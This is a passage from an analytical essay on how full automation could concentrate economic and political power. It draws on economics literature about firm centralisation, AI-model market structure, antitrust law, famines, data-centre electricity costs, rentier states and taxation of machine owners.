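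Their model builds on Hart's theory of ownership. A headquarters deals with N local managers, such as the managers of cafés in a chain. Managers who own their cafés work harder to improve them, because they can keep some of the benefit if they fall out with headquarters. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

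Here λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. α is the fraction of that effort's value without coordination that a manager could obtain alone, and K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can handle. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 20 cafés, λ has to be above 6. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only has to be above 1.2.

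In this model, the only disadvantage of central ownership is that it gives managers less reason to make an effort. Full automation would remove the managers and most of that disadvantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local, for instance where signals take too long to travel or the law requires a human decision. They also think AI agents might need authority to handle unforeseen situations, but one company could own all the agents.

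They find early signs of centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Across the private sector, the corresponding share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used US census data to show that companies that spend more on information technology become larger, and concluded that the technology is probably the cause.

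None of this proves that customers have less choice. A town where two national chains have replaced one family shop has more competition than before, even though national concentration has risen. The model also addresses which owner would produce the most, but doesn't predict the price. It gives a reason to expect large companies, but several of them could still compete with each other.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, points out that AI can also bring central knowledge to local managers. A café chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, and the franchise manual already covers most of what the local manager does. With a good enough AI, the manager could forecast demand and negotiate with suppliers without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also cites the millions of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace, but this example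 is less reassuring because Amazon sets the fees and rules. He acknowledges that his argument requires AI to be widely available from several competing developers.

### Can competitors keep up?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. This usually happens when the initial cost is large and the cost of serving each additional customer is low, as with railways. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs far more than answering another question, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest average cost.

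In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the initial cost of training creates a natural monopoly only if it is large compared with the market. They estimate that OpenAI might have spent $1 billion on training GPT-5 and about $5 billion on running its models, while it expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If so, several companies could pay for training and still make money.

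That comparison leaves out most of the cost of staying ahead of competitors. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of its computing capacity in 2025 went to research and training, so the computing for that work probably cost around $8 billion, well over half of the year's revenue. Few companies can afford to spend this much, and the number that can may shrink.

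Goldstein and Salib have a better argument about the companies just behind the leaders. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent just over $5 million training a model that was much better than GPT-4, which cost $100 million to train. The DeepSeek figure excludes earlier research. Goldstein and Salib write that railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen this fast.

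They also doubt that a company with many users can make its lead permanent by collecting their data. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so good problems matter more than user data. Customers may also prefer different models for different jobs, which leaves room for several companies.

Many of the developers behind the leaders publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. A leading developer can therefore charge a high price only for what its model does better than the best closed models of four months ago. Once people have copied the weights, the developer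 cannot take them back, so an open model also protects its users if the developer later refuses them access.

Four months could still matter a lot in a lawsuit, a cyberattack or a financial market, where the second-best model may lose every time. Developers might also stop giving their weights away. Anyone using an open model also needs hardware to run it, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the ability to profit from open models may depend on access to capital. Even if model developers competed fiercely, a few owners of chips and data centres could collect most of the profit.

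Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips, cloud computing and electricity out of their analysis, and they agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models. They describe a possible future where four AI companies each have annual revenue of $10 trillion but keep only 1 per cent as profit. Most of the benefit would go to other people, but Goldstein and Salib accept that a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain could capture it. Their argument against expecting a monopoly in AI models is fairly strong, but it does not apply to the supply of magnets or advanced chips.

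### Antitrust law and duties to serve

Antitrust law can stop competitors from fixing prices, block mergers and punish a company that uses unfair methods to keep rivals out. In the United States, it does not forbid a company from being a monopolist or charging a monopolist's price. If the firm in the example had become a monopolist just by building a better machine than anyone else, it could legally charge 51 for something that cost it 2. European law forbids dominant companies from charging unfairly high prices, though regulators seldom bring such cases.

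American courts are also reluctant to make companies do business with people they would rather avoid. In the *Trinko* case of 2004, the Supreme Court declined to use antitrust law against the telephone company Verizon for giving rivals poor access to its network. Vincent and colleagues quote Justice Scalia's reasoning that forced sharing could weaken the incentive to invest in such facilities. The same reasoning would protect many owners of mines or data centres. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when a monopolist ended a profitable arrangement to harm a competitor.

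People disagree about whether AI already needs more than this. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialists. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, warns that a cloud company with its own AI models could favour them over competitors' models. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law-journal article, discusses "compute neutrality" rules for suppliers of computing power, and nationalising the supply as a last resort.

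A duty to serve goes further than antitrust law. Electricity and water companies usually have to supply everyone in their area on the same published terms, and a public commission sets the price. Suppose the factory in the example also has a fixed cost of 1,000. The owner would lose 1,000 at a price of 2, so the commission has to allow a higher price. The lowest price that covers all costs is about 13.6, and at that price people would buy 86 units instead of the 49 that an unregulated monopolist would sell.

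Goldstein and Salib think such rules would be a disaster for AI. They argue that a commission would have to decide what the product should be while even experts disagree about how to improve it, and that temporary profits reward the companies that try. These are good objections for an industry that changes every few months, but they are much weaker for water, electricity or basic food, where the product is well understood and the main question is the price.

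The commission also has to know the owner's costs, which the owner has an incentive to exaggerate. Fully automated production might make those costs easier to check, since machines can record everything they use, but only if the commission can inspect the records. A duty to serve normally covers only customers who pay, so an electricity company that must connect every house on a street can still disconnect a household that stops paying its bills.

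## What would happen to people with nothing to sell?

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the machines that can do human work, and nobody else can use them. The owners trade with one another in goods that their machines produce, and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. They do this without hostility, because other people have nothing they want, much as a company disconnects a household that hasn't paid its bills.

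The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest and not from his benevolence. The post's argument is that self-interest feeds other people only while they have something to offer in return. Workers could not go on strike, because nobody would want their labour, and any basic income would depend on the owners' kindness. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that states do not rely on kindness when they collect taxes.)

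People with nothing that any owner wanted would be excluded from trade, which is different from being overcharged. A monopolist sets a high price because it wants its customers' money, whereas these owners would have no use for what the excluded could pay. The owners would not need to conspire to exclude them. Any owner would gladly deal with an outsider who had a copper mine or a beautiful voice, and an agreement to shun such people would be hard to enforce among 10,000 owners.

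### Do owners need customers?

Owners sell things to get other things, so they would gain nothing by selling to people who have nothing to offer in return. Suppose the owners gave these people £100 and then sold them £100 worth of bread. The owners would have their money back and less bread, just as if they had given the bread away. This counts against the common reply that the owners would ruin themselves because a factory is worthless if nobody can buy what it makes.

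The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky took this reasoning to its limit. In a passage quoted in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), he imagines that machines have replaced every worker but one. This worker keeps all the machines running, and they make new machines as well as goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists prefer to save, the machines can use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out.

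Owners could, as a matter of arithmetic, keep consuming and expanding production without selling anything to anybody else. Suppose they have 100 machines, each of which can make either one unit of consumer goods or a fifth of a new machine in a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. If 50 machines build replacements, the other 50 can make goods for the owners indefinitely. If 75 machines build new ones, the owners gain 15, lose 10 and end the year with 105, having consumed 25 units of goods. They can grow by 5 per cent annually if they keep three quarters of their machines building new ones.

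Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital*, objected that Tugan-Baranovsky's capitalists would build machines only to build more machines, a "merry-go-round in thin air". She thought he had mistaken arithmetic that worked on paper for a description of a real economy. Bukharin disagreed with much of her theory but shared this complaint. If coal and iron served only to produce coal and iron, he wrote, the last worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. If they also went into textile mills and breweries, the result would be more goods than the capitalists could possibly consume.

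Sismondi had raised the same difficulty in 1820, in a dispute with the economist John Ramsay MacCulloch that Luxemburg recounts. MacCulloch imagined 1,000 farmers and 1,000 manufacturers who each employed a hundred workers and sold their surplus to one another. Sismondi granted that a rich man might use up the lace and ribbons made by 10,000 workers, but said that no one could drink the wine made by that many.

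These objections show that owners would eventually tire of more bread and wine, but they don't show that owners would need poor customers. An owner with enough wine can stop making it and use the machines for palaces, medical research, armies or spacecraft. Some of those projects could use almost any amount of iron and energy. An owner might also build machines just to have more than a rival. Luxemburg would have called that pointless, but it would not make the economy break down.

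Customers matter much more before full automation, when most companies still sell to people who live on wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might still lay off workers who buy their products. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 30. If the worker spent the whole wage on the industry's products and finds no other income, the industry saves 70 by using the machine but loses 100 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, however, the firm that replaces the worker saves 70 and loses only 10 in sales. Each firm gains by automating, whatever the others do, but they all end up with lower profits when they all automate.

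Owners could make up for the lost sales, but in this example they would have to spend more on the industry's products than they saved by automating. Under milder assumptions, in which workers spend half their income on those products and replace 30 per cent of their lost wages, owners would have to spend half of what they saved on them. Bayraktar estimates that an extra dollar of AI profits, once it has raised the value of shares, adds only about 1.6 cents to consumer spending.

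*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the name "Ghost GDP" for growth in output that does not reach wages. If workers spend 80 per cent of their income and owners spend 20 per cent, a fall of ten percentage points in the labour share reduces consumer spending by 6 per cent of output. This could cause a slump, but cheaper goods would offset some of the lost spending because the remaining money would buy more. Owners might also invest what they do not consume, for example in data centres, which would create sales for the firms that build them.

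If people with nothing to sell could no longer buy goods, some owners would lose more than others. A supermarket chain needs shoppers with money, so its shareholders would have a selfish reason to support payments to people without jobs. The owner of a mine that supplied robot factories would not have that reason. Under full automation, supermarkets could also become a much smaller part of the economy.

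### Could everyone else keep their own economy?

If owners wanted nothing from the other eight billion people, those people could presumably use the skills they already have to go on farming, building and cutting hair for one another. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a human economy like this alongside an automated one, although in its version an autonomous AI owns the machines. The human economy hardly grows while the automated one booms, so the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. People in the human economy need not become poorer, and incomes among them might eventually become more equal.

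People in the human economy could also trade with the owners. The theory of comparative advantage explains why this can benefit both sides even if machines are better at everything. Econlib, an economics website, illustrates it with a master weaver in Lancashire who could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice. The master still left the winding to the apprentice, because it would have taken time away from weaving.

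Suppose a person can make four loaves or one shirt in a day, while a robot can make 400 loaves or 400 shirts. In the time it takes to make a loaf, the robot could make a whole shirt, but the person could make only a quarter of one. If they trade at half a shirt per loaf, the person can bake four loaves and swap them for two shirts, twice as many as the person could have sewn. The robot's owner gets each loaf for half a shirt instead of a whole one.

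But the price of renting a robot limits what the person can earn. In a day, the person bakes a hundredth of what a robot bakes. If a robot rents for £2,000 a day, nobody will pay the person more than £20 a day, and if the rent falls to £100, nobody will pay more than £1. Econlib cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages likewise approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

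Even £1 might be enough, because the robot's bread would cost only 25p a loaf. The baker could buy four loaves with a day's pay, as many as he or she could have baked. But this assumes that the baker has flour and an oven. Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade freely will be no worse off than if they had used their own labour and property without trading. For a person with no flour, oven or land, that could mean no bread at all. It also doesn't guarantee that they will live as well as they did before the robots arrived, when their neighbours had jobs and could pay them.

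Econlib's article is more hopeful because it expects computing power to stay scarce. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the article estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the size of an atom. This is a weak limit, because computing can also become cheaper in other ways. Scarcity would also help people less than the article suggests. If scarce electricity and land kept robots expensive, people's labour would be worth more, but they would also pay more for the electricity and land they had to buy.

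### One hectare and two farmers

Land is a problem for the idea of a separate human economy. Suppose a person needs 6 sacks of grain a year to live and can grow 10 by farming a hectare by hand. Then someone who operates farm machines, or wants a site for solar panels, offers 40 sacks a year to rent the hectare.

| | Farmer who owns the hectare | Farmer who rents it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | Harvests 10, needs 6 and has 4 to spare | Harvests 10, can pay up to 4 in rent and still live |
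| After the offer | Lets the land for 40 and has 34 to spare | Would have to pay 40 out of a harvest of 10 |

Both farmers have the same skills, and neither can compete with the machine. The one who owns the land becomes rich, while the tenant loses the farm. This can happen even if the landlord doesn't dislike the tenant, because letting the tenant stay at the old rent would now mean giving up at least 36 sacks a year.

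The tenant could still gain from trade. If the machine missed a few weeds, and pulling them by hand saved one sack of grain, the operator might pay the tenant up to one sack to do it. The deal could leave both better off, but the tenant would still be at least five sacks short of the grain needed to live.

If the operator grows grain, the hectare must yield more than 40 sacks to be worth the rent, so the district has more food than before, but the tenant still goes hungry. If the operator puts up solar panels, there is less grain, and other people's food may become more expensive too. The tenant could look for land that machines cannot use, such as a steep hectare that yields 7 sacks, and could live there if the rent was no more than one sack. But other tenants would want that land as well, and later machines might be able to work on steep ground.

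*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how, before the Industrial Revolution, a growing population competed for scarce land until one more worker produced only enough to survive. Under full automation, machines could add to the competition for resources as those extra people did, but multiply much faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which this competition makes basic necessities too expensive for humans.

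### Who holds the natural resources?

The example also shows how hard it would be to exclude people who own something that machines need. Christiano made this point about the 10,000 owners, who would also have to own or steal all the natural resources to leave everyone else with nothing. Otherwise, the rest of the world would build its own advanced AI later. He therefore thought the scenario looked more like a violent takeover than a peaceful withdrawal.

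This is a strong objection to the scenario as the post describes it. Countries with farmland, ore and sunlight could give machine owners access to them in exchange for machines. Some poor people might do better than richer ones. More than four-fifths of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares. A Kenyan with secure title to one of these farms would be like the farmer who receives 40 sacks, while an office worker renting a flat in London would be like the tenant.

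But people can lose their resources without violence. The farmer who owns a hectare could lose it after an illness, a bad harvest or a loan, and might never be able to buy it back. Growiec and colleagues also warn that two economies on one planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights. National ownership of resources also doesn't guarantee that citizens can eat. If a government or a few families hold a country's mines, most of its citizens own no share of them, just as the tenant owns none of the field.

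### Ireland and Bengal

Famines provide the best evidence of what happens to people who cannot afford food that others can. In Ireland, a blight ruined much of the potato crop from 1845, and about a million people died over the next several years. Many of the dead were labourers who had grown potatoes on tiny rented plots. Farmers owned the grain and sold it, partly to pay their own rents, and ships kept carrying it to England. As Sen pointed out, food can leave a starving district when the people there have lost their incomes.

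Ireland's grain exports alone did not cause the famine. In 1846 the country exported about 285,000 tons of grain and imported nearly 200,000, but the lost potatoes would have fed far more people than the exports could. In 1847 it exported about 146,000 tons and imported almost 900,000, most of it maize. By then there was food in the ports that the poor could not afford. The government employed around 700,000 people on public works early that year, often for wages too low to feed a family.

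Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. By his estimate, Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food that year than its average over the previous five years, and 13 per cent more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up prices. Rice in Calcutta cost about 6 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) at the start of 1942 and more than 30 by May 1943. The authorities and large employers supplied many of the city's workers with cheap rice, while rural labourers had to buy it at the market price with wages that had risen far less.

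People who sold things to their neighbours suffered too. When villagers had to spend everything on rice, they stopped paying for haircuts, and in some districts the price of a haircut bought 70 to 80 per cent less grain than before. This counts against the idea that people without access to machines could live by serving one another, because they could do so only if some of them could get food.

Critics think Sen underestimated the shortage. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued that the official crop figures were too unreliable to support Sen's conclusion, and the historian Mark Tauger pointed to a fungus that had destroyed much of the rice in the previous harvest. A cyclone and the loss of imports from Burma worsened the shortage. If the critics are right, Bengal is weaker evidence that people can starve when there is plenty of food. It is still good evidence about who goes hungry, because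 a shortage does not explain why most of Calcutta's protected workers survived while farm labourers died.

The famine also shows how people can lose land peacefully. A survey afterward estimated that about 260,000 families had sold all their rice land. Those families had owned the resource that everyone needed, but they sold it because they had to eat before the next harvest.

### What happened to the horses?

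The number of horses and mules on American farms and in towns fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced horses, as horses had replaced farm workers in Ricardo's example. Farmers had used around a quarter of American cropland to grow feed for these animals, and could now use it to grow something to sell.

Horses always had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but that work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them. Earlier machines had increased demand for horses. The number of horses grew with the railways, because horses carried goods to and from the stations, and fell only when engines could do that too. People therefore could not have predicted the decline from the preceding century of rising demand.

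Unlike horses, people can learn to repair tractors, own fields, vote and decide for themselves whether to have children, and they would protest if they were left to starve. The comparison is useful mainly as a reply to the claim that a market will always provide a living for anyone willing to work. The market did not provide one for horses, and nothing in the theory makes an exception for people who own no property.

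### Are data centres already outbidding households?

Electricity is one scarce resource for which machines could compete with people. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled American electricity markets hour by hour with and without data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average, and by much more in some regions. By 2028 the increase could reach 20 per cent with moderate construction and 50 per cent if companies build everything they have proposed and use it heavily.

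Households do not pay the wholesale price, however. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated that growth in data centres between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's electricity rate by 6 per cent. States with more data centres may differ in other ways, so the researchers used each state's mileage in a 1947 plan for interstate highways to isolate the effect of data centres. The plan predicts the location of data centres only moderately well, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

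Both results can be true, because much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much people use them. Suppose these fixed costs are $600, households use 100 units, and each unit costs $4 to generate. The price has to be $10 a unit to cover these costs. A data centre then buys 50 units and pushes the cost of generation up to $5 a unit. The fixed costs, now spread over 150 units, come to $4 a unit, so the price falls to $9. But if the grid needs another $300 of equipment to serve the data centre, the price rises to $11.

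Texas households may end up paying more for electricity. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs* (2026) examines 371 announced data-center projects in the state. In one representative case, they add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household electricity costs by 2030, or about $18 a month for a home that uses 1,100 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale power prices and the rest from transmission charges. New gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Nationally, average electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster in 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* attributes this to a range of regional causes and not to growing demand alone.

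Computer memory is a clearer case of people being outbid for goods that machines use. Three companies make nearly all of the world's main type of memory chip, and in 2025 they shifted production towards the kinds that AI data centres use. The price of memory for home computers more than doubled in the last months of that year. In December, Micron, one of the three, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger, faster-growing customers.

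Households competing for laptops and electricity are still far from the tenant's situation. They have wages to bid with, and they can live without a new laptop. Regulators watch electricity prices, and suppliers can expand, though new chip factories take years to build.

### How far would a small income go?

The automation that ended people's wages could also make most goods extremely cheap. Suppose somebody spends £6,000 a year on things that machines can make and £4,000 on rent, and owns £20,000 worth of shares that pay £1,000 a year. Today, those dividends would support them for about five weeks. If machine-made goods fell to a hundredth of their price, the same goods would cost £60 a year. A person who owned their home could then live on the dividends and have £940 left, enough to buy machine-made goods that now cost £94,000.

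The tenant would do much worse. If the rent stayed the same, the tenant's costs would fall only to £4,060, and if it tripled, they would rise to £12,060, more than before automation. A tenant who no longer had to live near a job could move somewhere cheaper, which might help a lot as long as machine owners did not want that land too.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that rents might rise or fall, using a model with one good that machines make and another in fixed supply. When the machine-made good gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on it overall, which leaves less for the owners of the scarce good. If people soon have enough of the machine-made good, they spend less on it and more on the scarce one, so the owners of the scarce good earn more. Bread is probably an example of the second case, since a person can eat only so much of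 it. What people can obtain therefore depends on how much of the scarce assets they own and on their other purchasing power.

Gifts and transfers could take only a small share of the giver's income. In the example of the hectare, the landlord could give the former tenant 6 of the 40 sacks and still have 34, at least 30 more than the old rent. Giving each of eight billion people $5,000 a year would total $40 trillion, about a third of present world output. If automation multiplied output by ten, the same sum would be about 3 per cent of the total. If 10,000 owners shared that output equally, about 330 of them could support everybody else out of their own incomes, so the post's scenario requires nearly all the owners to be indifferent.

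Supporting people with nothing to sell would cost little, but that does not mean anybody would pay for it. About 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day, though raising them all to that line would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's income.

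## Could governments still tax or overrule the owners?

If a few per cent of a much richer world's income could support everyone, governments could collect it in taxes. They already take a far larger share from people who would rather keep their money. The worry must therefore be that governments would stop wanting to tax owners for everyone else's benefit, or would become unable to. People who expect governments to stop wanting to usually argue that rulers have looked after ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If so, full automation would end ordinary people's political power as well as their wages.

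### Why elites extended the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson assume that a ruling elite would rather not have democracy, because poorer voters would choose policies it dislikes. The elite allows democracy when it comes to fear those policies less or a revolt more. Suppose the elite has an income of 100. Voters would take 20 of it, but refusing them the vote would create a 50% chance of an uprising that would cost the elite 60. Refusing would cost 30 on average, so the elite does better to allow democracy.

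An elite that feared revolt could also redistribute income and keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson think it offered the vote instead because nobody would have believed a promise to keep redistributing, which the elite could break once the unrest ended. With the vote, people could continue to demand redistribution in quieter years.

*Is Democracy a Fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains how industrialization changed the elite's reasons for accepting or resisting democracy. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters because an estate is fairly easy to divide among the people who farm it. Dividing a car factory is harder and would probably reduce its output, and the owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from some popular policies, such as free schools, because they needed educated workers. People had moved to cities, where crowds could gather quickly, and unrest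 in one place could disrupt a long chain of suppliers. Governments that wanted mass armies had to worry that conscripts would refuse to serve.

Automation would undo most of this. If strikes did no harm and robot police cut the chance of an uprising to one in twenty, the elite in the example would lose only 3 by refusing the vote. Garfinkel also expects voters without work to demand more redistribution, since many would live on welfare payments and nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working harder. That would give the elite a stronger motive to end democracy when doing so had also become less risky.

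Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, while democracy has been spreading for only two centuries. Witch-hunting in Europe also rose and vanished over about two hundred years. He would bet against democracy in the long run, but he accepts that theories like Acemoglu and Robinson's are hard to confirm, leave many cases unexplained and leave out culture.

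But the theory also holds that industrial elites tolerated elections partly because voters could not easily seize capital that might be moved abroad. If robot factories could be moved even more easily, their owners might have little reason to abolish elections. People could then keep their votes but still be unable to tax the owners much.

### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Other writers expect the same result for different reasons. Carvalho emphasises that social classes have always depended on each other. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and owed them protection in return. A rich family with enough robots could live without other people's help, so it might lose its sympathy for them as well as its material interest in them. Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. He also cites research finding that local governments in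 China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced unrest.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) treat governments and companies more like investors. A government builds schools, roads and courts partly because they make citizens more productive, which brings in more tax. If machines produced nearly everything, this spending would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have less reason to fund their schools.

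This argument is much stronger for a dictatorship than for a democracy. Voters want schools whether or not the treasury profits from them, and Drago and Laine count votes as a separate reason for governments to care about people. Losing the financial return on schools could matter so much to an elected government only if it first stopped depending on votes.

Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more concerned with the people who work for the state. Police officers, soldiers and officials can refuse an order or apply it leniently, and a government may lose their support if it badly mistreats the population they come from. Replacing them with machines could remove this protection even if elections continued. This could happen without any elite planning it, because governments might automate their armies and offices just to keep up with rival countries. In this account, politicians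 could also lose influence if they came to rely on AI systems to write laws and explain existing ones.

What might help depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is that the elite can act without being held to account, ordinary people's ability to enforce their claims matters most. If it comes from automating the state, a country could keep human soldiers and judges even when machines were cheaper, though it might then worry about neighbours that replaced theirs.

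### States that live on oil

Rentier states are the closest thing to a real test. They get much of their revenue from oil or another resource and relatively little from taxing their citizens' work. A ruler with an oil field can pay for an army without taxing anyone. *The Intelligence Curse* puts petroleum's share of state revenue at about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway.

Ross (2015) reviewed a large body of research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. He noted that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other resources do not show the same consistent pattern.

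But countries with a lot of oil differ from other countries in many ways, and one of those differences might explain why they are less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore compared each country with itself at different times. Comparing Saudi Arabia before and after it found oil, instead of comparing it with Denmark, separates the effect of oil from that of lasting differences, such as those in history or religion. Using long historical records, they found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy. The version published in 2011 describes unobserved, lasting differences between countries as the most serious source of bias in earlier work.

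Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data, which start in 1800, and argued that oil's effect had changed over that time. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after that. This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, because an average over two centuries can hide an effect that exists only in the last few decades. The finding also fits the theory, which is about the money that reaches the ruler rather than the amount of oil in the ground.

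Another objection is that dictatorship might cause oil wealth, because dictators might pump more oil than elected governments. Ross replied that the bias probably runs the other way. Oil companies avoid unstable and undemocratic countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no political effect, badly governed countries should therefore appear to have less of it.

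### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest civil service and a critical press, when it found oil. It put much of the money into a state fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that Norway was not unusual in staying democratic. They studied rises in the world price of a country's main export, which the country's own politics seldom affects, and found that these windfalls had no effect on the political system of democracies. In a later version, *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, they added that very stable autocracies such as Saudi Arabia also changed little, while less stable ones such as Nigeria and Venezuela changed more.

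Rulers who don't depend on taxes can differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, wrongly includes Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

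The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think that autocrats share oil money when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan, for example, faced a serious rebellion in the early 1970s. Under full automation, a ruler with machine soldiers and good surveillance might have no rebellion to fear, and so no such reason to share. Drago and Laine also point out that a ruler who gives people money out of fear can stop when the fear passes, which is the point Acemoglu and Robinson make about bread.

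They also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where untapped minerals are worth perhaps $24 trillion and almost three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But unmined minerals do not pay for a ruler's army. Congo's poverty has a lot to do with war and a weak state, so we can learn little from it about governments that no longer need taxpayers.

The evidence from oil is therefore more worrying for people who already live under a dictatorship than for people in an established democracy. Full automation would be a harder test, though, because no democracy has ever had a population whose work was worth nothing. Even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and officials, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

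The comparison with oil states also leaves out private owners. Oil money usually goes straight to the state, so these cases show whether rulers share money they already control. Income from automated factories would go to private companies first, and a government would have to collect it from them.

### Who depends on whom?

In the comments on *The benevolence of the butcher*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60 per cent of income. He also points out that owners depend on the state at least as much as other people do. A shareholder cannot personally defend a factory, and nearly everything owners have consists of legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will enforce it.

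Christiano thinks reliable machines would make formal authority more important, since a robot would follow its instructions where a human guard might hesitate. But he sees no reason for this to favour owners over governments. An owner has formal control of a factory, while the government has formal control of the army and the power to tax. Elections also settle who succeeds a ruler, and disputes over succession used to be a common cause of war in monarchies.

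The post's writer replied that present institutions rest on mutual need and might last for a while out of habit, but would weaken as people discovered what they could now do without consequences. Another commenter said that a military coup requires many people to keep a secret, whereas machine soldiers would not inform on anyone. Christiano had accepted part of this, writing that the possibility of revolts and coups checks governments today and that a country with a machine army would need stronger formal checks to replace it.

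His argument is a strong reply to the idea that owners would automatically escape the state, since a company that refuses to pay tax can lose its land, its licences and the protection of the courts. The argument gives less assurance that the state would tax owners for everyone's benefit, because an army that obeys the government will also obey a government that has stopped holding fair elections.

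### Support for people who do not work

Trammell and Ho reply to the pessimists that rich countries already transfer a lot of money to people whose work employers do not value highly, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich countries spend around 8 per cent of their income on public pensions alone, a larger share than it would take to give every person $5,000 a year in a world ten times as rich.

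Trammell and Ho describe how governments could keep collecting taxes even if only owners paid them. Suppose 100 owners each owe 10 a year, and their taxes fund a court that will impose a fine of 50 on anyone who refuses to pay. Each owner pays because the other 99 are funding the court. But if 60 owners refused together, the court might not have the money or support to fine them, and the other 40 would then have little reason to pay. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such arrangements can be fragile. By the same logic, the rich could support everyone through voluntary gifts that they all expected of one another, but nobody proposes relying on that.

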